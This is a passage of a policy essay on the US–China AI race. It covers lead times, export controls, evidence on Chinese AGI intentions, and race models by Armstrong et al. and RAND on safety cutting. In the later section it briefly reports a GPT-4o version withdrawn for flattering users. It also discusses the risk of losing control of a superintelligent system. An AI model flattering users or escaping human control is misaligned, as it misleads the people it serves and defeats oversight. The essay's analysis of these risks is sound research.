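A rival's adoption can also change what a weapon is good for. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had it and added barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. If targeting software follows the same course, an army that planned its attacks around a temporary lead might find a few years later that neither side could advance.

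The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies. He argues that in past industrial revolutions, the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely rose fastest, even when another country led in invention. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used new machinery across many industries. This process took decades. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than its record of invention suggests, which would favour the United States in a long contest. In 2025, the security company Recorded Future also expected the spread of AI to decide who gained most from it, but was unsure which country was ahead. Measured by patents, China led in many industries.

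Steam engines and machine tools could not train the people who used them, so their history may be a limited guide to AI. An AGI might redesign a factory or teach headquarters staff to use it, so that adoption took months instead of decades. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers this possibility in a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Including losses is useful because a country that built AGI first could still lose power if it frightened its allies into turning to its rival, or if it kept its best system at home while the rival sold a slightly worse one to most of the world.

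Diffusion theory is much more reliable for the Pentagon's kind of AI, which has to fit into existing ships, headquarters and habits, than for a system that could do most of that work itself. Nobody has yet seen a military adopt such a system.

### Whether export controls can lengthen the lead

The United States tries to lengthen its lead mainly by limiting the chips China can buy. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that by distillation, which leaves about six and a half months.

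A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so if each doubling lengthens the lead equally, each adds a little over three months. Tighter controls that raised the ratio to 32 to 1 would then add about three months, before accounting for distillation. Ending distillation altogether would add six or seven months, as much as two further doublings. These are rough figures based on past trends and reported second-hand, but they suggest that controls can lengthen a lead by months rather than years, and that protecting the models may matter as much as withholding the chips.

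Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why Chinese laboratories have kept up. It says they have excellent researchers but too little computing power, and make up for the shortage by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models. Anthropic loses business to distillation, so it has an interest in stopping it. Qian, who is much less worried about China, agrees that chips are the bottleneck. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra electricity can't replace missing chips. She also doubts that China will soon catch up by attracting researchers home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

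By late November 2026, pressure on chips and distillation seemed to be having some effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap between US and Chinese models at up to nine months. If, for illustration, China needs 18 months to field a model and the United States needs 24, a nine-month lead in models would still give the United States only a three-month lead in fielding them.

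Computing power gives a second advantage that the gap in months doesn't measure. A country with sixteen times as much could run about sixteen times as many copies of an equally good model, for example to search enemy software for flaws. Efficient models would reduce this advantage. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, though prices are only a loose guide to how much computing a model uses.

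Export controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. That is an argument against relying on controls for decades, but it matters much less if the important events will happen in the next two or three years. People's views of export controls therefore depend heavily on when they expect AGI.

In December 2025 Donald Trump loosened the export controls, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could previously sell there. It was still useful the following April, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s and a newer Nvidia chip.

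Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. This argument is sensible if Washington is competing for a share of the world market over many years, but makes little sense if a few months' lead could settle the balance of power. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". If the sales had cut the American advantage from 16:1 to 8:1, they would have shortened that lead by about three months, before accounting for distillation.

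How much the sales reduce the US lead depends on how many chips China buys, and Beijing has pressed its companies to use Chinese ones. But the decision to allow them is still good evidence of what Washington believed. An official who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would not have let China buy the chips it most needed in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Yet a month later Hegseth told his department that it was in a race and that speed wins. Together, the two decisions suggest that the administration wanted to win but had not agreed on what it was trying to win.

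### Evidence that would settle the premise

Researchers could start by measuring the delay for particular abilities instead of averages. They would record when an American model first ran its own code in about half of the browser tests, and how long a Chinese model took to match it. Kimi K3 still scored zero in July 2026. If AI is speeding up American research more than Chinese research, the delay should grow with each new ability. AISI found that the cyber gap shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by the middle of 2026. Epoch's later figure is near the top of that range, but it comes from different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has started to grow again.

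Fielding times need to be measured in the same way. For every model it buys, the Pentagon could record when the model was publicly released, when an ordinary unit first used it, and when that unit began to do better in exercises. American intelligence agencies could estimate the same dates for China from purchasing notices and exercises. If Chinese units consistently went through these stages six months faster, most of the present lead would be of very little use in a war.

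Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how long a lead would need to last. There can't be a single answer, because it depends on what the lead is for. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can download a model as good as today's best. A few months could be enough to repair the most important networks, if their owners start at once. A plan to deter an invasion of Taiwan until 2035 would need a lead lasting about nine years, or a new one every few months.

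## Whether China is racing for the same thing

The third premise of the case for racing is that China wants to win, which is important because a lead over China matters most if China is trying to take it away. People who expect a great deal from AI usually accept this premise on less evidence than people who expect little. The goal could be better weapons, a more productive economy or superintelligence, and a country can race for one of these while paying little attention to the others.

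### How high stakes lower the standard of proof

Suppose the United States loses 10 units by racing, in money and whatever else it gives up, and 100 by coming second to China. If p is the probability that China is racing, holding back has an expected loss of 100p, so racing is the better choice when p is above 10 percent. An official who expects superintelligence might put the loss from coming second at 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 1 percent. She and an official who puts the loss at 100 could read the same intelligence, agree that the chance China is racing is about 5 percent, and give the president opposite advice.

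High stakes can justify acting on a small chance, as in the case for buying military AI that is probably overrated. But very little evidence is strong enough to push an estimate below 1 percent. Say the second official starts with a 20 percent chance that China is racing. She then learns that Beijing has spread its scarce chips among many companies, which she considers four times as likely if China isn't racing as if it is. Her estimate should fall to about 6 percent. That is low enough to change the advice of a colleague who uses the 10 percent standard, but not her own, because she uses 1 percent. To get below that, she would need evidence about 25 times as likely if China isn't racing, and a secretive government rarely provides evidence that strong.

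The sum also rests on the assumptions that racing always prevents defeat and adds no danger of its own. In the table, the cost of racing stays at 10 while the other assumptions change.

| Cost of coming second | Effect of racing | Racing pays if the chance that China is racing is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Always prevents defeat, adds no danger | 10% |
| 1,000 | Always prevents defeat, adds no danger | 1% |
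| 1,000 | Always prevents defeat, but adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing 1,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | Adds the same danger, and prevents defeat only half the time | 6% |
| 1,000 | Always prevents defeat, but adds a 10 percent chance of the disaster | 11% |

The disaster might be a war, or losing control of a superintelligent system. If an official puts the harm of coming second at 1,000 because of superintelligence, she should expect losing control of it to do at least as much harm. If she leaves out the harm from losing control, her optimism about the technology only lowers the standard of proof for racing.

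Racing by the United States can also change what China does. Suppose the chance that China races is 10 percent if the United States holds back and 50 percent if it doesn't. Suppose also that when China races, the United States is always defeated if it held back and defeated half the time if it raced. Holding back then has an expected loss of 100. Racing has a certain loss of 10 plus a 25 percent chance of losing 1,000, for an expected loss of 260. Racing is therefore much worse, even though the 10 percent chance that China races anyway is ten times what the simple calculation required to justify racing.

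Even when the arithmetic favours racing, it only gives the United States a reason to act as though China might be racing, not evidence that it is. Officials who have prepared for a possibility for several years can easily start to describe it as a fact.

### Mirror-imaging

Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as they do. With a new technology, this includes assuming that the rival shares their beliefs about what the technology can do. An American analyst who thinks the first country with AGI will dominate the world might reason that, if she worked in Beijing, she would build AGI as fast as possible and hide the project. If she then finds no sign of such a project, she may conclude that the Chinese are hiding it well, without having used any information about China.

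A Transformer article argues that American policymakers and technology leaders treat China as a "two-dimensional mirror" for their own hopes and fears about AGI. It gives reasons to think that Chinese views differ. Many in Washington and Silicon Valley expect AGI to come from training language models with more and more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), think true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something with many uses more than a mind that surpasses ours. When a Chinese company says it is pursuing AGI, American readers may therefore imagine a different project from the one its engineers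 have in mind.

Assuming that a rival thinks as you do sometimes leads to the right prediction. After the United States used the atomic bomb in 1945, Stalin ordered his scientists to hurry, much as an American leader would have done in his place. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar assumption when he expected China to race once its leaders took AGI seriously. He was predicting what they would come to believe, so he could be right even if they did not believe it yet.

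Critics of the race can make the same mistake. A researcher who worries about losing control of AI may read a Chinese statement on safety and assume its writers share her fears, when they may be more concerned about political control or China's image abroad.

### Better weapons, economic use or superintelligence

The most quoted evidence is the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the source of Eric Schmidt's warning that year. In it, China's State Council set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, points out that the plan's economic target was ordinary. The council aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he converts to about $190 billion in today's dollars. He compares this with a commercial forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. People who expect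 AGI to double economic output within a year or so would find the council's target far too small.

The 2017 plan is therefore good evidence that China wanted to lead an important industry, but very poor evidence that it wanted superintelligence. The council wrote it five years before ChatGPT, so it is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders have come to think since.

The newer AI Plus policy is meant to get companies throughout the economy to use AI. Its most urgent aims are to raise growth and cope with China's demographic problems, according to Transformer, which calls it the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. The policy contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. In an article for the People's Daily, the main state newspaper, China's top economic planning body compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy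 at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party usually asks what a technology can do for its goals five years from now.

China's leaders do mention AGI in the Five-Year Plan they released in March 2026, where they promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that they haven't committed to any one approach. That seems right, though a government at the start of a large programme might use the same words.

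A race to put AI to economic use could still threaten the United States. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, describes how Chinese companies put open models to work in factories and use the data this produces, which nobody else has, to improve their AI. Limits on chips for training may not stop this, because open models need less computing power to deploy. According to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of a Reuters story, the commission warned in August that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting industrial data that could help it build better robots for companies and armies. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries rise by spreading a technology widely, this may be the Chinese effort that matters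 most in the long run. But it would take many years, and an American crash programme to build AGI would be a strange response to it.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees a different commercial plan. In a November report on Chinese AI models, it argues that Beijing backs the release of open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and that Chinese developers have begun to make money from that dependence. The committee's chairmen compare the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that small American telephone companies bought for years and that Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. If the committee is right, China is competing hard for customers and influence. Publishing a model's weights helps with that, but it would also give rivals access to any decisive weapon. Chinese companies could stop publishing weights as their models improve, however, so their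 openness so far doesn't rule out a later race for superintelligence.

There is strong evidence that China is pursuing military AI. Chinese officers use the word "intelligentised" for warfare that uses AI throughout sensors, weapons and command. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the party congress that China should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. Procurement records suggest that the armed forces were serious about these plans. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies made public in 2020. The contracts included autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition.

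Much of that list would be familiar to the Pentagon, and none of it requires superintelligence. The contracts are evidence of a race, in the loose sense of the word, for better weapons. They don't cover what the Chinese military has bought since language models became useful, and a secret AGI project would probably never appear in public tender notices. More recently, the commission has reported that the military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. Such chips could train a very large model or run targeting software, so the demand for them doesn't show which use the military intends.

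Statements by Chinese companies are the best evidence for a race to AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. His employee Liu Shengyu predicted that AI would match Liu's own skills within a year, which is close to what some American researchers expect. But founders may talk about building AGI to attract investors and talented recruits, as American founders do, and they can want AGI without wanting China to use it to rule the world.

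The Chinese companies' ambitions look weakest when judged by their funding. By Transformer's figures, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market launch, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, widely used and able to work in physical machines.

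Low spending is weaker evidence about China's aims than it looks, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. In the same 2024 interview, Liang said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A laboratory that wants a vast data centre but can't get the chips will spend about as little as one that never wanted it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for companies with so few chips. By that reasoning, China's apparent lack of interest in scaling may partly be a sensible response to the chip shortage, and could change if it ended.

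China's large investments in AI and its security precautions don't clearly show that it is pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a paper on rival views of what AI will bring, cites Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. But a state bank is a natural source of finance for an industry, whether or not the goal is AGI. Protecting researchers from foreign questioning would also make sense whether the government valued them for weapons, exports or superintelligence.

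China's chip policy suggests that its government is not racing to build AGI. Transformer reports no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which any serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would need. Beijing has also pressed companies to use Chinese chips even when Washington was willing to sell better ones. A government that expected the next two years to settle the balance of power would probably buy the better chips now and worry about its own chipmakers later.

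### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report to Congress. The top recommendation of 32 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

Lovely searched the 793-page report for the evidence behind that statement and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending the American programme. The commissioners did describe a Chinese government that wanted to lead the world in AI and protect its industry from American pressure. SpaceNews reported that they attributed China's progress to state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies. These are reasons to think that China is competing in technology, but they do not show that it is racing to build AGI,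 which the case for a Manhattan Project depended on.

He also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model when it is a company. In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as systems as good as or better than people in every cognitive field and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The muddled definition matters much more than the slip about OpenAI, because a laboratory that built a system as good as an average engineer would have succeeded under the first half of the definition but still have years to go under the second.

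Lovely compared the report with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the warning, and it helped justify a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had dozens. The comparison shows that officials can be confidently wrong about a rival, though it can't show that they are wrong this time.

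One reader agreed that China had probably not been racing but still thought Lovely's case was badly flawed. He argued that the 2017 plan is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think now, because nearly everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. If China's leaders had decided to race, he thought, they had probably done so recently. He also considered the technical mistakes irrelevant, because someone can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously.

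Lovely replied that he had also used more recent evidence, such as a July 2024 party document that Sheehan considered the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership, though Lovely had warned readers not to take such documents at face value. His main argument was that the commission's failure to produce evidence of a Chinese AGI race was itself fairly convincing evidence against one, since the commissioners had every reason to publish proof and plenty of room for it. This is a strong objection to the report, but it is weaker against the premise that China is racing to build AGI, because the best evidence of a secret programme would probably be secret too.

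Congress did not move quickly to build what the commission proposed. Katzke and Futerman judged soon afterwards that the idea was gaining influence but had not significantly changed military or industrial policy, and that most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China.

The commission itself then gave other matters more prominence. Its leading recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. On AI, it drew attention to new AI-driven warfare systems that it believed were helping to transform China's armed forces, as Fox News' *Sen. Hagerty highlights 'serious threats' AI poses as US, China competition escalates* (2025) reports.

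The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes chapters on how China uses data and on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations, lists independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before they are used in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. It also lists a requirement that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China show that the sales won't take manufacturing capacity that Americans need. The summary mentions no AGI programme, although a short news item could leave one out. In August the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, had called a national data strategy its most important recommendation.

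The commission is still interested in AGI, since "Two Loops" repeats its 2024 definition. But in 2026 it described China as mostly seeking industrial data, foreign customers and better weapons. If the commissioners had found strong evidence since 2024 that China was racing to AGI, they would probably have put it near the front of the paper.

They may not have been in a good position to find it. Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that Beijing sees the commission as influential in American policy, so letting the heads of leading companies speak frankly to it would bring risk and little benefit. American officials thus know little about the people whose intentions matter most, which makes it tempting to rely on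 their own assumptions.

### Leadership in AI and leadership in superintelligence

In their March 2026 threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They also judged that China aims to take the lead in AI by 2030. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* shows that the agencies had given the same date a year earlier and that China's State Council had given it in 2017.

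The agencies' judgement deserves more weight than a newspaper column because they have access to secret information. But China's 2030 goal appears in a public document, and their judgement doesn't specify what China wants to lead in. A country could lead by selling the most models, running the most automated factories or building superintelligence. The agencies also had a shorter period in mind, since the introduction to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) says they concentrate on threats during the next year.

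Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has looked at the stronger claim that China is racing to superintelligence so that it can dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

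Ó hÉigeartaigh and the intelligence agencies can both be right. China may want to be the leading AI power by 2030 without having a programme to build superintelligence. People go wrong when they combine the high probability of one claim with the high stakes of the other. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that China is racing for better weapons, and losing that race would do 100 units of harm. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that it is racing for superintelligence, and losing that race would do 1,000 units. The expected harm is 90 units for the first race and 50 for the second. Someone who hears that China is almost certainly "racing in AI", and that coming second in AI would do 1,000 units of harm, will multiply 90 percent by 1,000 and expect 900.

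Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is about who tells the story, and a story Americans made up could still be true, or become true later. American companies have found it useful. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that as early as 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official eventually decided this was a sales pitch. Chinese state media have an interest in the opposite story. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, accuses the United States of hyping a Chinese AI threat. Because both sides have an interest in the story they tell, evidence from chips and budgets matters more than their rhetoric in judging what Beijing is doing.

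Some observers see China moving closer to the American view. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't yet racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson goes further in *AI and Global Security* (2026), which describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. He is clearly right about the companies. On the superpowers, it matters whether he means that both are competing in AI, which few people would deny, or that both are trying to reach superintelligence first.

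The public evidence supports the third premise well for better weapons and economic use. For superintelligence, it shows several ambitious companies and a government that has begun to use the term AGI but has not concentrated its money or chips on building it. This is enough to reject the claim that China has no interest in superintelligence, but it falls well short of showing that China is racing to build it.

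### Signs that would settle the premise

A Chinese race for superintelligence would be hard to hide completely, because Beijing would have to give up other things it wants. Official slogans require no such sacrifice, so Beijing's choices about scarce resources are better evidence of whether it is racing.

| What to watch | In a race for superintelligence | If China mainly wants economic use and better weapons |
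|---|---|---|
| Chips already in China | Most go to one or two enormous training projects | Many companies, factories and military units share them |
| Foreign chips | Beijing takes every good one it can get | Beijing protects its own chipmakers, even if training suffers |
| The best models | The state guards their weights as military secrets | Companies publish them or sell access widely |
| Plans and budgets | AGI has its own money and deadlines | Officials set targets for how many firms use AI |

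Any one of these signs could mislead. Beijing might pool scarce chips to waste fewer of them, and a company might stop publishing its models to charge for them, as most leading American companies do. Several of the signs together would be much harder to explain in other ways. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

How much China gives up to pursue AGI is also evidence of how important it thinks AGI is. Suppose China has a million advanced chips. If it commits 50,000 of them to a national AGI laboratory, that might be a prestige project, or insurance in case the Americans are right. If it commits 700,000, hospitals, factories and the armed forces will go short, and it is hard to think of a reason to accept those shortages other than a belief that AGI will be decisive.

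American intelligence agencies could replace the single judgement about leadership with three estimates, for weapons, economic use and superintelligence. They could attach a probability to each and say what would change it. For example, they might put the chance that the Chinese government is funding a dedicated AGI project with at least 100,000 advanced chips at 8 percent, and commit to raising it if satellites showed a very large data centre that served no customers. Officials could then weigh each probability against what is at stake in that area, and a later Congress could check whether the agencies had been right. The estimates would still depend on how much the agencies know about work inside Chinese laboratories, and present evidence suggests they don't know very much.

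The order of events also matters. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its plan for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but it suggests how the premise that China is racing could come true. If Beijing began to concentrate its chips only after Washington had launched an AGI project, China would be racing partly because the United States had decided to.

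## Whether racing makes the United States safer

The fourth premise of the case for racing is that moving faster is safer than restraint. Speed can improve safety, as when a navy repairs its networks in a week instead of a year. But a country can also get ahead by skipping tests, and researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out when a country would do this.

### How competition reduces safety

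In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

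Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 start from the same safety level s, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Its AI works with probability s, so the extra wins raise its expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team whenever s is above one half, and both teams keep cutting until they reach that level. The winner then causes a disaster half the time. If both had kept s at 1, each would still have had an even chance of winning, and there would have been no disasters.

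With n teams that know nothing about each other's skill, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table compares the results for µ = 1 with those for a race in which every team knows how skilled all the others are.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | If everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
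| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, more rivals and more enmity make a disaster more likely, as expected. Less intuitively, so can the teams' knowledge of each other's skill. When they have that knowledge, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and its safety level equals the lead divided by e, the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, it is only 30 percent safe. Two closely matched teams take enormous risks because each can see how close the other is.

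This part of the model supports Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, who both want a long American lead partly so that developers have time to be careful. But in the model, halving the second team's enmity makes the leader as safe as doubling the lead. If chip controls lengthen the American lead but also make China more afraid of an American victory, they improve safety less than the longer lead alone would.

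How much safety a team chooses also depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When µ is high, a team can be careful without losing much of its chance of winning. At µ = 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about each other's skill choose full safety without any agreement. An American official who thinks chips and expertise will decide who builds AGI first can therefore accept more caution than one who thinks skipping tests will decide it.

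Armstrong and colleagues assume that cutting safety makes a team faster, so their results can't be evidence that it does. The teams in their model also can't stay out of the race.

### When both countries would rather go slower

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which two countries have more of a choice. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace, or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from dangers such as losing control of AI, its misuse by terrorists, and a war between great powers.

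A country that accelerates while the other is careful raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, for example, accelerating gains it 20. The table shows the expected benefit for the United States, and China's position is the same.

| Shared cost (c) | Both careful | Only the US accelerates | Only China accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
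| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by staying careful. When the cost is 30, a country that accelerates against a careful rival ends up 10 worse off than by staying careful, so both will stay careful as long as each expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Staying careful still takes a lot of trust, since with these numbers the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that China will too.

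In the model, Washington has a reason to care how China would fare in second place. If B, the payoff for finishing second, rises from 20 to 70, a country gains only 7.5 by accelerating, and even the smaller shared cost makes restraint stable. The United States would raise B for China by believably promising to share the benefits of AGI, and lower it by announcing that it intends to dominate the world with AGI.

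In the model, the shared risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once China has accelerated, American caution adds no safety. Two hurried projects probably carry more risk than one, so this assumption makes the model less favourable to restraint than it might be. Abraham and colleagues list it among the assumptions they would like to change, along with the assumption that being first is better than learning from whoever was first.

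They also consider countries that choose each round whether to race, until one of them builds AGI. A country that breaks an agreement can then expect the other to retaliate, but only if there is time before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the countries can expect nine more years of ordinary progress first. If the chance is 50 percent, they can expect one. People who think AGI is very near therefore have the most reason to want an agreement, but they should also expect it to be less stable because there is little time to retaliate.

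Many people who want to race say that losing to China would be too terrible to risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, responds that restraint can be stable whenever the chance of losing control of AI is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 percent. The harm of losing to the rival isn't in the formula because nobody loses the race if nobody builds the AI.

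The harm of losing the race does affect how much trust each side needs. With the same values and a 20 percent chance of losing control, if losing the race is as bad as winning is good, each country should hold back when it is more than 44 percent sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 71 percent. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory therefore has good reason to demand strict inspections, but the dread alone doesn't show that an agreement would fail.

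Abraham and colleagues think restraint can last only if each country can check what the other is doing. This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerns information about how strong a rival is, not about whether it is keeping its word. An inspector's report that a Chinese data centre was running only permitted work could calm Washington, while a leaked test showing that China's best model was one month behind could alarm it.

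Checking compliance with an agreement on AI is a harder problem. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes accounting for computing power. Because chips can do only so many calculations a second and few factories make the best ones, inspectors could try to establish how each country used most of its chips. This would be a way to limit "dark compute", or computing power whose use nobody can explain. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful. They argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see economic and military secrets. They would rather have leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with separate hardware.

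### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that developing AGI quickly could make the world safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. They assume the worst, and may strike early for fear of being weaker later. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

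Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. It could model how a blockade or a set of sanctions would affect each side, and warn leaders that a move they meant as defensive would look like an attack to a rival. The governments would keep their own systems but could agree on how to test them and present the results. They might agree on what was likely to happen next even without trusting each other's intentions.

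Her argument depends on how much racing raises the yearly risk of war. Suppose uncertainty brings a 1 percent chance of war each year. The total risk is then about 18 percent over 20 years and about 5 percent over five. Getting to AGI in five years instead of 20 would therefore make everyone much safer, provided that hurrying didn't make each year more dangerous. If hurrying raised the yearly risk to 5 percent, the total over five years would be about 23 percent, and the slower path would be safer. Racing is the safer choice only if it raises the yearly risk to less than about 3.9 percent, and that is before counting accidents with the AI itself.

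But in Kreps's historical example, the crises between 1945 and 1962 came after the atomic bomb arrived. If AGI follows the same pattern, its arrival won't end the uncertainty, because governments will still have to find out what a rival's system can do and how its owners mean to use it.

Her argument also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published tests and the amount of computing power in use. But she grants that an open country could lose out to a secretive one. The volume's editors ask whether competition makes transparency less likely. It probably does, because a laboratory that believes a few months will decide the future has a strong reason to hide its progress.

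Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the speed of the race is the danger. He cites AI companies' documents that describe outside testing lasting from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He accepts that testers have become more efficient, but points out that companies still release models with faults they could have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

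This is better evidence that competition makes developers less careful than a model can provide, though it doesn't establish how much harm resulted. It also concerns competition among companies, most of them American, that would probably keep cutting corners even if China stopped developing AI. A race between governments could add to the pressure on these companies, and would make governments less willing to reduce it through regulation.

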